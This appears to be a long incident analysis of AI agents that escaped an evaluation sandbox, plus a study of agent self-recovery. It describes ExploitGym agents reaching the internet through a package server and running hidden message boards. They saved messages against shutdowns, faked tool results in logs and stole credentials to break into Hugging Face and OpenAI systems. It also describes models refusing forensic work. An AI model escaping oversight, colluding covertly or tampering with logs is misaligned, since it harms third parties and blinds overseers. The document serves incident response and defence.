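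Compensation is harder when other organisations hold the data. In another of the study's scenarios, an agent has sent patients' ages, ethnicity and postcodes to partner hospitals without complete records of consent. The partners have already loaded three batches into their own systems, so deleting the original files would achieve little. The agent's owner would have to stop the hourly exports, ask every hospital to delete what it received, and perhaps send anonymised replacements. The owner would depend on the hospitals' cooperation and may never be sure that all the copies have gone.

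Before allowing an agent to take an irreversible step, a planner should write down the compensating action and who must approve that action. Sometimes no compensating action exists, which is a good reason not to let the agent take the step. The compensating action must also be safe to repeat. In the online shop with the doubled refunds, a program that charges customers to recover the extra money could lose its connection, try again and charge them twice.

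### Whether agents can repair their own damage

Li and colleagues also tested whether an agent can do this work itself. To learn what people consider a good recovery, they first had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, and asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew eight qualities from the answers, each scored from 1 to 5: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of side harms, communication, and respect for the user's choices.

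A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans and generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Priorities varied by setting. For example, speed mattered more in city traffic scenarios, while communication and user choice mattered more in mental health support. The general preference suits containment but is a poor guide to eradication, because a narrow repair may leave a working key behind.

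The test, called BackBench, has 50 tasks on virtual Linux desktops. They cover lost access to systems, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. Each starting situation comes in two versions, one with a limit of 15 steps and one with a limit of 50. A step is a single action, such as a click or a command. The agent learns what has gone wrong and how many steps it has.

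Li and colleagues compared three systems, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was the model alone. The other two generated ten plans for each task and carried out the best, which a second model chose either by applying the eight qualities or by relying on training from the 1,130 comparisons. Human judges then watched pairs of attempts and picked the better one. The researchers turned these choices into ratings with a formula that also underlies chess rankings, in which each system has a strength *p*:

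*probability that judges prefer A to B = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))*

The system with the trained chooser rated 120 points above the model alone, so judges would prefer it about 67% of the time. The system that applied the eight qualities rated 75 points above the model alone, so judges would prefer it about 61% of the time. Both gained most on the 15-step tasks, so choosing a plan carefully seems to help most when the agent has little room for error.

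These ratings show only which of two attempts people preferred, so a system could win most comparisons and still fail to repair much of the damage. The judges' standards also varied. On 130 pairs of plans that two people rated independently, agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues attribute this to honest disagreement about what makes a good recovery. That is probably part of the reason, but such low agreement also makes it harder to know what the trained chooser learned.

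The speed score is of limited use for a response plan. It is an opinion, on a scale of 1 to 5, of how quickly someone could carry out the entire plan, and it doesn't record when the harm stopped growing. A plan that cuts off the network in the first minute and then spends three hours on repairs might score worse than one that takes an hour and contains the harm only at the end, even though the first is far better for a shutdown window. The step limits don't measure time to containment either, since they count actions instead of seconds.

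The tests also began after someone had detected the harm and described it correctly. Lemkin and Crane had no such help, and wrong information about their backups was a large part of their problem. An agent that wrongly assumes recovery is impossible may choose a plan that would be sensible if that were true but doesn't fit the actual situation.

Letting an agent with live credentials repair its own mistake is also risky. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after an error and sometimes make it worse while trying to fix it. It would be safer to stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and have another system propose a recovery plan, which a person then tests on a copy of the data.

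## How OpenAI responded to its agents before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in, so OpenAI had far more time to act than the nine seconds in which an agent deleted the PocketOS database.

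The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents away from other systems. Agents often need to install software, so the sandbox gave them access to Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted itself. That server could reach the internet, and the agents found ways to get online through it.

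Nearly all public information about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI. The company published a technical report on 26 August 2026, with a table that times many events to the minute. On the same day, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three researchers from the two groups spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, so no outsider has checked the company's account of staff decisions except advisers it hired.

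### The timeline from May to July

The table follows OpenAI's account, with times in UTC. "None recorded" means only that OpenAI mentions nothing.

| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on the package server, then used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None recorded |
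| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the research network | Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level intrusion, but their leaders were unaware of the message board | Take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
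| 7 July | Began new ExploitGym runs | The routes that responders had found were blocked | Resume cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | None recorded | None recorded |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users, broke into the company's systems and copied private data and code | None recorded | None recorded |
| 16–17 July | Were in the middle of a new attack on OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Ask Hugging Face whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
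| 19 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets | An alert at 12:03 showed unusual activity, with no known link to Hugging Face | Begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | None recorded | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Notify Hugging Face, block ExploitGym, remove the agents' accounts and repositories |
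| 23–29 July | None recorded | Copies of the main model and related models still existed | Lock the weights by 23 July, stop training and inference on 25 July, shut down a further checkpoint on 29 July |

OpenAI reconstructed most of the agents' actions afterward. Nobody watching on 8 July could see the whole sequence, so it is fairer to judge each decision by what staff knew at the time.

### What an earlier stop would have prevented

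The first actionable signal, around 26 May, was forbidden internet access. This was reason enough to intervene, even if nobody could predict what it would lead to. OpenAI then had about 45 days before its agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and less time after each later signal.

| Harm | Time of harm (UTC) | After the 27 June alert | After OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July | After renewed internet access on 8 July |
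|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials | 11 July, 04:38 | About 2 weeks | 5 days 9 hours | 3 days 5 hours |
| Agents copy private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | About 15 days | 7 days 5 hours | 5 days 1 hour |
| Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets | 19 July, 14:43 | About 22 days | 13 days 19 hours | 11 days 15 hours |

In late May, a team knew that agents were exchanging messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. OpenAI does not explain what the team thought this meant or whether it told anyone. That day, agents in an unrelated research workload also used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and created a repository on the site, so outsiders were already affected. It is unclear whether the team knew this.

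A stop in May would have delayed training runs for several research models. That could have been expensive, but OpenAI did not plan to release those models, so no customers were waiting for them. Cutting the package server off from the internet while someone investigated would have been cheaper. Either measure might also have changed what the models learned. The model behind most of the July intrusion trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. In a later review, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of its training runs, and that training had reinforced such behaviour. Fixing the server in May instead of July might have prevented some of that learning.

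The alert of 27 June gave responders stronger evidence, because they had traced network scanning to a particular test and had seen the message board. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but responders seem to have discovered this only on 5 July. The on-call staff may have had an understandable reason for letting the run continue, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software and scanning could have looked like part of the test. The message board and the use of a shared server as a route into the network are harder to explain this way.

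Stopping one evaluation run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a set of scores. It would probably have kept the agents from running their own programs on the server from 29 June onward and prevented the outage of 4 July. It would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which different runs carried out after being launched in July. To prevent that, OpenAI would also have had to investigate fully and hold off similar tests until the investigation was finished.

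On 5 July, responders did much of what a good plan would require. They took the compromised server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, they blocked the vulnerable routes they had found and told the software's developer about the flaw. But they treated the server as the problem and paid too little attention to the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the server cleared the message board only as a side effect.

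OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July looks like the worst of its missed chances. By then it knew that agents had taken over an internal system. METR understands that OpenAI had already paused some evaluations, so a longer pause would only have added a delay. The old messages were in the saved storage, where responders could have read what the agents had been planning. Responders could also have checked whether any alarm would sound if the agents tried again. According to METR, the new runs began at about 21:00 that day. Agents reached the internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06.

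OpenAI reports no alerts during the next eleven days. It monitored its agents' chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so the incident is a favourable test of them.

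OpenAI had one more chance to discover its agents' role after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI had been testing hacking agents and had found an internal intrusion less than two weeks earlier, so it had reason to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face, even though there were many possible culprits and its own agents were not obvious suspects. The search would have taken little effort. It would have come too late to protect the stolen code, but it might have prevented the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

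### OpenAI's admission and its critics' charge

OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed early signals, but its wording differs between documents. In the technical report, it writes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which admits a failure and not just that a faster response was possible.

OpenAI's explanation is mainly organisational. It says its agents' misbehaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. This fits the timeline, since one team saw the message board in May and on-call responders saw it in June, yet the leaders of the July response didn't know it existed. An ordinary shared written record might have been enough for them to recognise the July outage as the third warning.

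Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, charges that on several occasions staff saw agents using a message board and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. The charge is well supported for 27 June, when on-call staff explicitly advised against stopping. For May, OpenAI admits only that a team observed the behaviour. The team may have decided to let it continue, or may not have understood it. Mowshowitz also complains, fairly, that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning, which would settle the question.

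*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article of 29 September. Months before the incident, two employees reportedly emailed executives because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no new security measures followed.

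If this is accurate, it is more serious than a mistake by on-call staff, because the employees had warned about monitoring, which these evaluations lacked. The employees are anonymous, though the newspaper viewed the messages. Their warning was apparently about monitoring in general, so it does not show that executives knew about the message board. The warning also suggests why someone on call on a Saturday might have hesitated to stop a test that management wanted finished.

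Stopping at every sign of cheating would also have been impractical because, according to OpenAI, models often take shortcuts in training, usually by finding answers on public websites. But a rule to stop only when agents left their sandbox or took over shared systems would have applied to the warnings of May, June and early July and not to ordinary shortcuts.

### How the agents worked together

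OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

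Many agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer.

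METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The agents' assigned task would therefore have been a poor guide for responders trying to predict their next target. The intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer lacked the relevant check.

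Agents used the board to continue work that others had started but run out of time to finish. The agent that began the main board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent coordinated projects involving hundreds of others and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. A few refused to join the attack and called it unethical in their reasoning, but no monitor was reading that reasoning.

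Discoveries also spread quickly among the agents. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and another posted a working copy of the method. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Once the others had read about the method, stopping the agent that found it would have achieved little.

The next day, most of the leading agents stopped at once, but the intrusion continued. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended together, and all eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the board and the stolen credentials remained, and about 23 hours later, agents that were still running copied Hugging Face's private source code.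 The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

METR's reconstruction has weaknesses. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

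About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's evidence seems stronger on this point, because METR describes a transcript in which the displayed result plainly does not match the command. A log of tool calls is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot alter the system that records them, which is another reason to compare the log with others kept elsewhere.

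### The response of 19 and 20 July

The alert that finally led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs concerned OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

By then, the agents had caused further harm. They read the 956 secrets at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a shutdown within that time would have prevented it. Those secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. Just before 16:00, agents gained full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. OpenAI does not say how much of the delay came from detection, triage, decision or execution. The alert arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, which may explain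 part of the delay. The two earlier alerts were dated 27 June and 5 July, which were also weekend days. An organisation that runs powerful agents at weekends needs someone on duty then who can stop them.

OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face by following up the agents' files. Its responders found an account on an outside storage service where agents had kept credentials and other material. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among the saved files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the same incident. It had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

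OpenAI discovered these events in almost the reverse order they happened. It first noticed the latest attack on its own systems, then connected its agents with Hugging Face, and later traced the behaviour back to the spring. A message intended only to get a password changed also identified the victim, which is a good reason to immediately contact the owner of any credential found among an agent's files.

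In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six computing jobs that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They later blocked all ExploitGym runs, sharply restricted network access and removed the package server from the research environment. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster. These measures were much broader than the stop on 5 July, and OpenAI no longer assumed that it knew every route the agents could use.

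### Leftover access between runs and models

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its administrator passes. They left key material and code in a part of the server that other agents could read. On 19 July, agents in a separate run attacked OpenAI. They found the material and used it to make a new administrator pass, which the server accepted.

These agents were running a different model, which OpenAI describes as a relative of Astra, its next planned release at the time, with different later training. The leftovers worked for any agent that could find and use them, whatever model it ran, so blocking only the model that had carried out most of the Hugging Face attack would not have stopped the attack on OpenAI.

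A stolen signing key is especially hard to deal with because anyone who holds it can keep making valid passes, even after responders remove the accounts created with it. For the same reason, OpenAI points out, the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the server. A responder who looked only for suspicious running jobs might have found nothing between 13 and 19 July. The remedy is to replace the key, but OpenAI had not yet noticed that it had been stolen.

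The agents also left behind access passes to the package server, which they obtained on 9 July and which would last a year. They put a tampered software image on the server under a trusted name. A test machine could have loaded and run the image automatically long after the agent that planted it had stopped, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The outside storage account held more credentials and files, which OpenAI's own shutdown controls could not affect.

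In an earlier case, agents appear to have tried to keep their messages available. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes a public website that agents used as a message board in May and June. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. The agents discussed how to preserve their messages after shutdowns, and when a volunteer moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they created backups whose names began with "ZZZ". A board on someone else's website is harder to clear than one on a company's own server, because the company has to find it and then ask the owner for help.

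When OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July, it erased the old messages but not what the research model had learned in training while the old message board was in use. On 8 July, agents running that model found a new way to leave messages. It is difficult to prove how much their earlier training contributed, and METR did not investigate it. But OpenAI found that training had reinforced such communication, so it is risky to restart a model just because its old notes are gone.

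To end an incident like this, responders need a list of everything the agents created, copied or obtained, including things on other companies' systems, and someone responsible for removing each item. Responders should then try the old keys and passes to confirm that they no longer work, before allowing any similar agent to run, even one based on a different model.

### Finding every copy of the model

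OpenAI also had to find the model itself. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main research model and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop after the earlier report. Staff may have counted the derived models separately, or the first search may have missed some work.

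On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. The next day, staff identified another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. The announcement may still have been accurate, since OpenAI does not describe this checkpoint as a copy of the prototype. The difference matters little for containment, because a closely related checkpoint might behave the same way.

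The extra checkpoint was found ten days after the alert of 19 July, even though the whole family of models was for internal use only. Its low traffic may explain the delay. Responders who search for heavy use of a model will miss a copy that one team runs occasionally or a stored copy that nobody is running. A laboratory could shorten the search by keeping a register of every checkpoint, where each copy is, who can start it and which later models came from it. Responders should check the register against the actual storage, since researchers make copies and forget to record them.

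The register should also cover less obvious descendants, because a model can influence later ones by producing their training data, even if nobody copies its weights. METR notes that checking whether this research model had contributed to OpenAI's products in that way was outside its scope.

OpenAI kept the weights but moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. Keeping the weights preserved evidence, but the restrictions prevented METR from running the main model to test why it had behaved as it did. A better arrangement would let a few outside investigators test such a model on an isolated machine, once the people in charge of containment agree that it is safe to restart.

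## How Hugging Face responded as the victim

Hugging Face could not switch off the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and Hugging Face did not learn whose they were until 20 July. Instead, it shut them out by replacing stolen credentials, disconnecting and rebuilding its machines, and fixing the flaws they had exploited.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the agents lost their access. A technical timeline followed on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company later corrected its wording on how long the incident lasted. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of them inside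 Hugging Face. The timeline refers to a single agent, but METR later counted about 700 in the attack.

### From a foothold to administrator access

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents used as their base a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. While driving them out, Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base and matched them against Hugging Face's own logs. Because they retrieved only some of the agents' logs, the total is a minimum. It is also a poor measure of harm, because most of the actions failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

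The agents acted much more often once they were inside. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports 1,135 actions on Friday, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on Saturday. The times below come from noze's summary and OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Got a Hugging Face server to disclose its own credentials |
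| 05:04 | Posted credentials where other agents could use them |
| 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| By 19:53 | Took full control of one machine and began spreading to others |
| 20:18 | Took a key to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Gained administrator access to several clusters, or groups of linked servers |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Copied private source code |

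OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one place to administrator access and control of machines across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze, they had administrator access after about six and a half hours, but OpenAI puts that step closer to midnight and describes the access as read-only at first. Either way, a responder who first looked on Sunday morning would have been too late to confine the agents to one machine.

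The agents needed no new flaw for the step at 22:43 because they used a shared account that a set-up error had given administrator rights. Narrower rights would have given responders more time. Hugging Face accepts that a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company points to how many routes the agents could try and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed.

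### Why the early alerts did not bring a faster response

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. It uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and the connection between several signals revealed the break-in. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary dates the first alert. The team cut the agents' network access on Monday, shortly before the last recorded action at 14:14. That was about 46 hours after the first command on a Hugging Face server and almost 58 hours after credentials were first exposed.

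Several monitoring tools produced signals during the attack. According to noze, nobody connected them at the time because the system failed to raise the severity of the alerts. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* places the failure later, after the system had connected the signals but before it alerted the on-call team. Both accounts describe a failure of triage, in which the warnings did not reach the people who could act on them in time.

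Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this did not happen on the Saturday. But faster paging helps only if the system recognises that a signal is serious. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the agents' early probes each looked too minor to escalate. A better rule would count related signals together, so that several minor ones from the same server could page a responder.

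SANS also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers. No employee has a reason to use a fake credential, so a single attempt to log in with one justifies a call at 3 a.m., even without other signals. These agents tested many of the credentials they found, so a decoy among the secrets they took on Saturday might well have exposed them that day. Decoys cost little, but staff must keep track of them so that routine tests don't set off false alarms.

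Hugging Face was also lucky in how the agents behaved. SANS judged that they were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. Responders would have had fewer signals if the attacker had wanted to hide, and far less time if it had wanted to delete things.

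### Containment without control of the agents

By the time it disclosed the incident, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. These measures prevent different harms, and each has a gap that another must cover.

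| Measure | What it can still prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Close the flaw | New break-ins by the same route | Intruders already inside or holding other keys |
| Cut network access | Further copying and remote commands | Programs already running, and data copied earlier |
| Rotate credentials | Further use of the stolen keys | Anything the agents took with those keys |
| Rebuild machines | Hidden programs and altered settings | Working keys and copies kept elsewhere |

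The dataset service disclosed credentials about eleven and a half hours before the first command at 16:07 on Saturday. In that time, responders could probably have prevented most of the harm by taking the service offline and replacing the credentials. By Saturday night, closing the original flaw would no longer have been enough, because the agents had a key to the company's private network. Late on Sunday, they used the key to connect the machine at Modal to that network. From there they could reach 181 devices, according to noze.

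Cutting the agents' access before rotating credentials is safer, because agents that still have administrator access to a company's secret store can read the replacement keys as soon as responders create them. The agents had also copied one of Hugging Face's signing keys, which the company had to replace. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, which is another reason to close the known paths at the same time.

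Cutting off the agents' instructions was difficult because they had no server of their own for Hugging Face to block. They passed messages through ordinary public websites, including more than a hundred single-use addresses at one service, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. Programs on the compromised servers checked one of those datasets for new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face could remove that dataset because it ran the site, but few victims would have that advantage. For other companies, the practical answer is to block all outgoing traffic from sensitive servers except to approved destinations, though this may interrupt some legitimate work.

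The intrusion could still have done worse harm by spreading to other companies through a tampered package, because many developers install software that Hugging Face publishes. The agents changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but OpenAI says nobody merged or released it. Hugging Face's review, as noze summarises it, found no unauthorised changes to code, presumably because the draft was already gone. Hugging Face also checked that published packages matched their expected digital fingerprints. The harm would have become irreversible once someone outside the company downloaded a tampered package, so checking the packages before then was as urgent as clearing the servers.

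### Copies that a rebuild cannot recall

Hugging Face could rotate its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the theft of its data. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and rebuilding all its servers would not have removed those copies.

According to the company's timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another security test. The company found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets, but the agents also stole source code and production credentials. In its earlier disclosure, the company had advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, which was a sensible precaution while it was still finding out what the agents had taken.

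According to OpenAI, agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. They also copied a 731-megabyte file to the machine at Modal, and hours later to OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI can delete its copy of the file and Hugging Face can remove the public archive, but neither can be certain that nobody else downloaded the archive while it was public. The encryption protects the archive only as long as outsiders cannot work out the key, and Hugging Face's investigators decoded most of the agents' encrypted material.

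Monitoring software at the security firm HiddenLayer (2026) found two public repositories that the agents had used to exchange material, and automatically listed their contents and past versions. HiddenLayer was studying threats, but a criminal could use similar software to find such repositories.

After data has been stolen, responders can still limit what others do with it. They can ask known holders to delete their copies, notify the dataset owners, and search the stolen code for passwords and exploitable flaws. Test authors can replace questions whose answers have leaked. By 00:50 on Monday, more than 13 hours before the last recorded action, it was too late to prevent the code from being copied, but Hugging Face could still repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

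### The commercial models that refused to help

To decide which credentials to replace, Hugging Face needed to know which ones the agents had found. Reading more than 17,000 log entries by hand would have taken too long, and the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. SANS notes that the logs also contained long stretches of the agents' commentary, as well as test code that resembled malicious software.

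Hugging Face first sent this material to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not tell a responder studying an attack from someone preparing one, since both would submit the same commands and malicious code. The July disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini reports from the later timeline that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work."

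The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because the model's weights were open, Hugging Face could run it on its own machines, so the evidence, including the stolen credentials, did not have to leave the company. The model helped investigators decode messages, reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials involved. Hugging Face says this work took hours instead of the usual days. SANS says it took about a day, compared with three or four in the past.

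The refusals probably did not prolong the break-in. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' external logs while it was stopping the intrusion, so it must have done much of the analysis around or after Monday's cut-off. A delay could still have caused harm, because any stolen key the investigators missed would keep working. A company without AI help can reduce this danger by replacing every credential the compromised machines could reach, without waiting to learn which ones the intruder used. Hugging Face began doing this as a precaution.

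### Emergency access for defenders

The argument for giving defenders special access is that incidents contain material that filters are likely to block. SC Media argues that a defensive model is of little use if it refuses to process malicious code and stolen credentials. Attackers may face no such limits. Fortune (2026) reported that in the same month, the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. Defenders also have little time, and cannot spend a day persuading a model's provider that the emergency is real.

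An attacker can also pose as an incident responder when asking a model for help. If the model explains how malicious code works and why it failed, it may help the attacker fix the code. Requests from a company under attack deserve particular suspicion because the intruder may control its accounts. In this case, the agents had working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, so a message from an employee's account would have been weak evidence that the employee sent it.

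dyb, in *Everyone Took the Wrong Lesson from the Hugging Face Breach*, rejects the claim that the incident shows American safety filters handicapping defenders against Chinese models. The objection has force. When Hugging Face described the imbalance, it suspected that its attacker had used either an unrestricted open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. The agents in fact came from a laboratory that had switched off safeguards for a test. The case therefore shows that filters can obstruct an investigation, but is weak evidence about the advantage that criminals gain from avoiding them. Hugging Face also stated that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

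A reasonable compromise is to approve defenders before an incident. The provider could verify the organisation, agree on named contacts and confirm an emergency by phone instead of through the organisation's own accounts. Access could then cover decoding evidence and finding stolen credentials, but should not automatically include writing new attacks. The provider could record every request and set a date for the access to expire. An approved employee could still misuse the access, but the risk would be much lower than if the provider lifted the filters for anyone who reports an emergency.

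A company should not rely only on emergency access, however good, because the provider's service may be down or the company may have no right to send customers' data outside. SANS writes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A team should test its chosen model on old attack evidence in advance, on a machine the intruder could not reach. Hugging Face already had the skills and equipment to run a large model. A small company may have neither, so emergency access or an outside forensic firm could matter much more to it.

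### Two investigations of the same event

Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately until 20 July, when the stolen credentials revealed the connection. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July.

By 20 July, Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's package server and the agents' outside storage account. Such indicators of compromise help another organisation recognise the same intruder. The date Hugging Face found them is not public. If Hugging Face had them by 17 July and had asked OpenAI about the server by then, OpenAI would have had at least 38 hours before its agents read the 956 secrets on 19 July. That would probably have been enough time to stop the test runs and prevent the theft.

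Hugging Face disclosed that the attacker's software appeared to be based on a security research tool. This and the thefts of security-test data were reason to ask the main AI laboratories directly, even before anyone knew which model was responsible.

Hugging Face also had reasons for caution. Publishing the indicators could have warned a human attacker to move elsewhere, and a customer who calls after a break-in may be connected with it. Asking OpenAI privately about one server would have been less risky. The person who took OpenAI's call needed the authority to ask, and OpenAI needed someone who could search its research systems for the answer.

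OpenAI could have started the exchange much earlier by warning Hugging Face in May about the exposed tokens that OpenAI's agents were using. Hugging Face could then have searched its public pages for more of them. On 10 July, agents found 14 working user credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, about 19 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets. Revoking those credentials might not have stopped the agents, since they could look for others, but it would have removed an easy way to publish files on the site.

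Exchanging logs would also have helped the two firms work out the order of events. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the first command with full control ran in the Modal customer's program at 04:01 on 9 July, but the first command of any kind in OpenAI's record ran there at 08:30. One firm may have missed earlier actions, or their clocks may not have matched. Investigators should keep both times until they can explain the gap, because an error of four and a half hours could make a warning that came before the harm seem to come after it.

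## Intrusions that developers and testers discovered late

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their old test records for similar events, and both found some. These intrusions had ended long before anyone looked, so the companies could not stop them. In the same month, a British government testing body caught its agents three days after they began to misbehave.

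| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication, exact date not public | August |

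### The Medicare statistics portal

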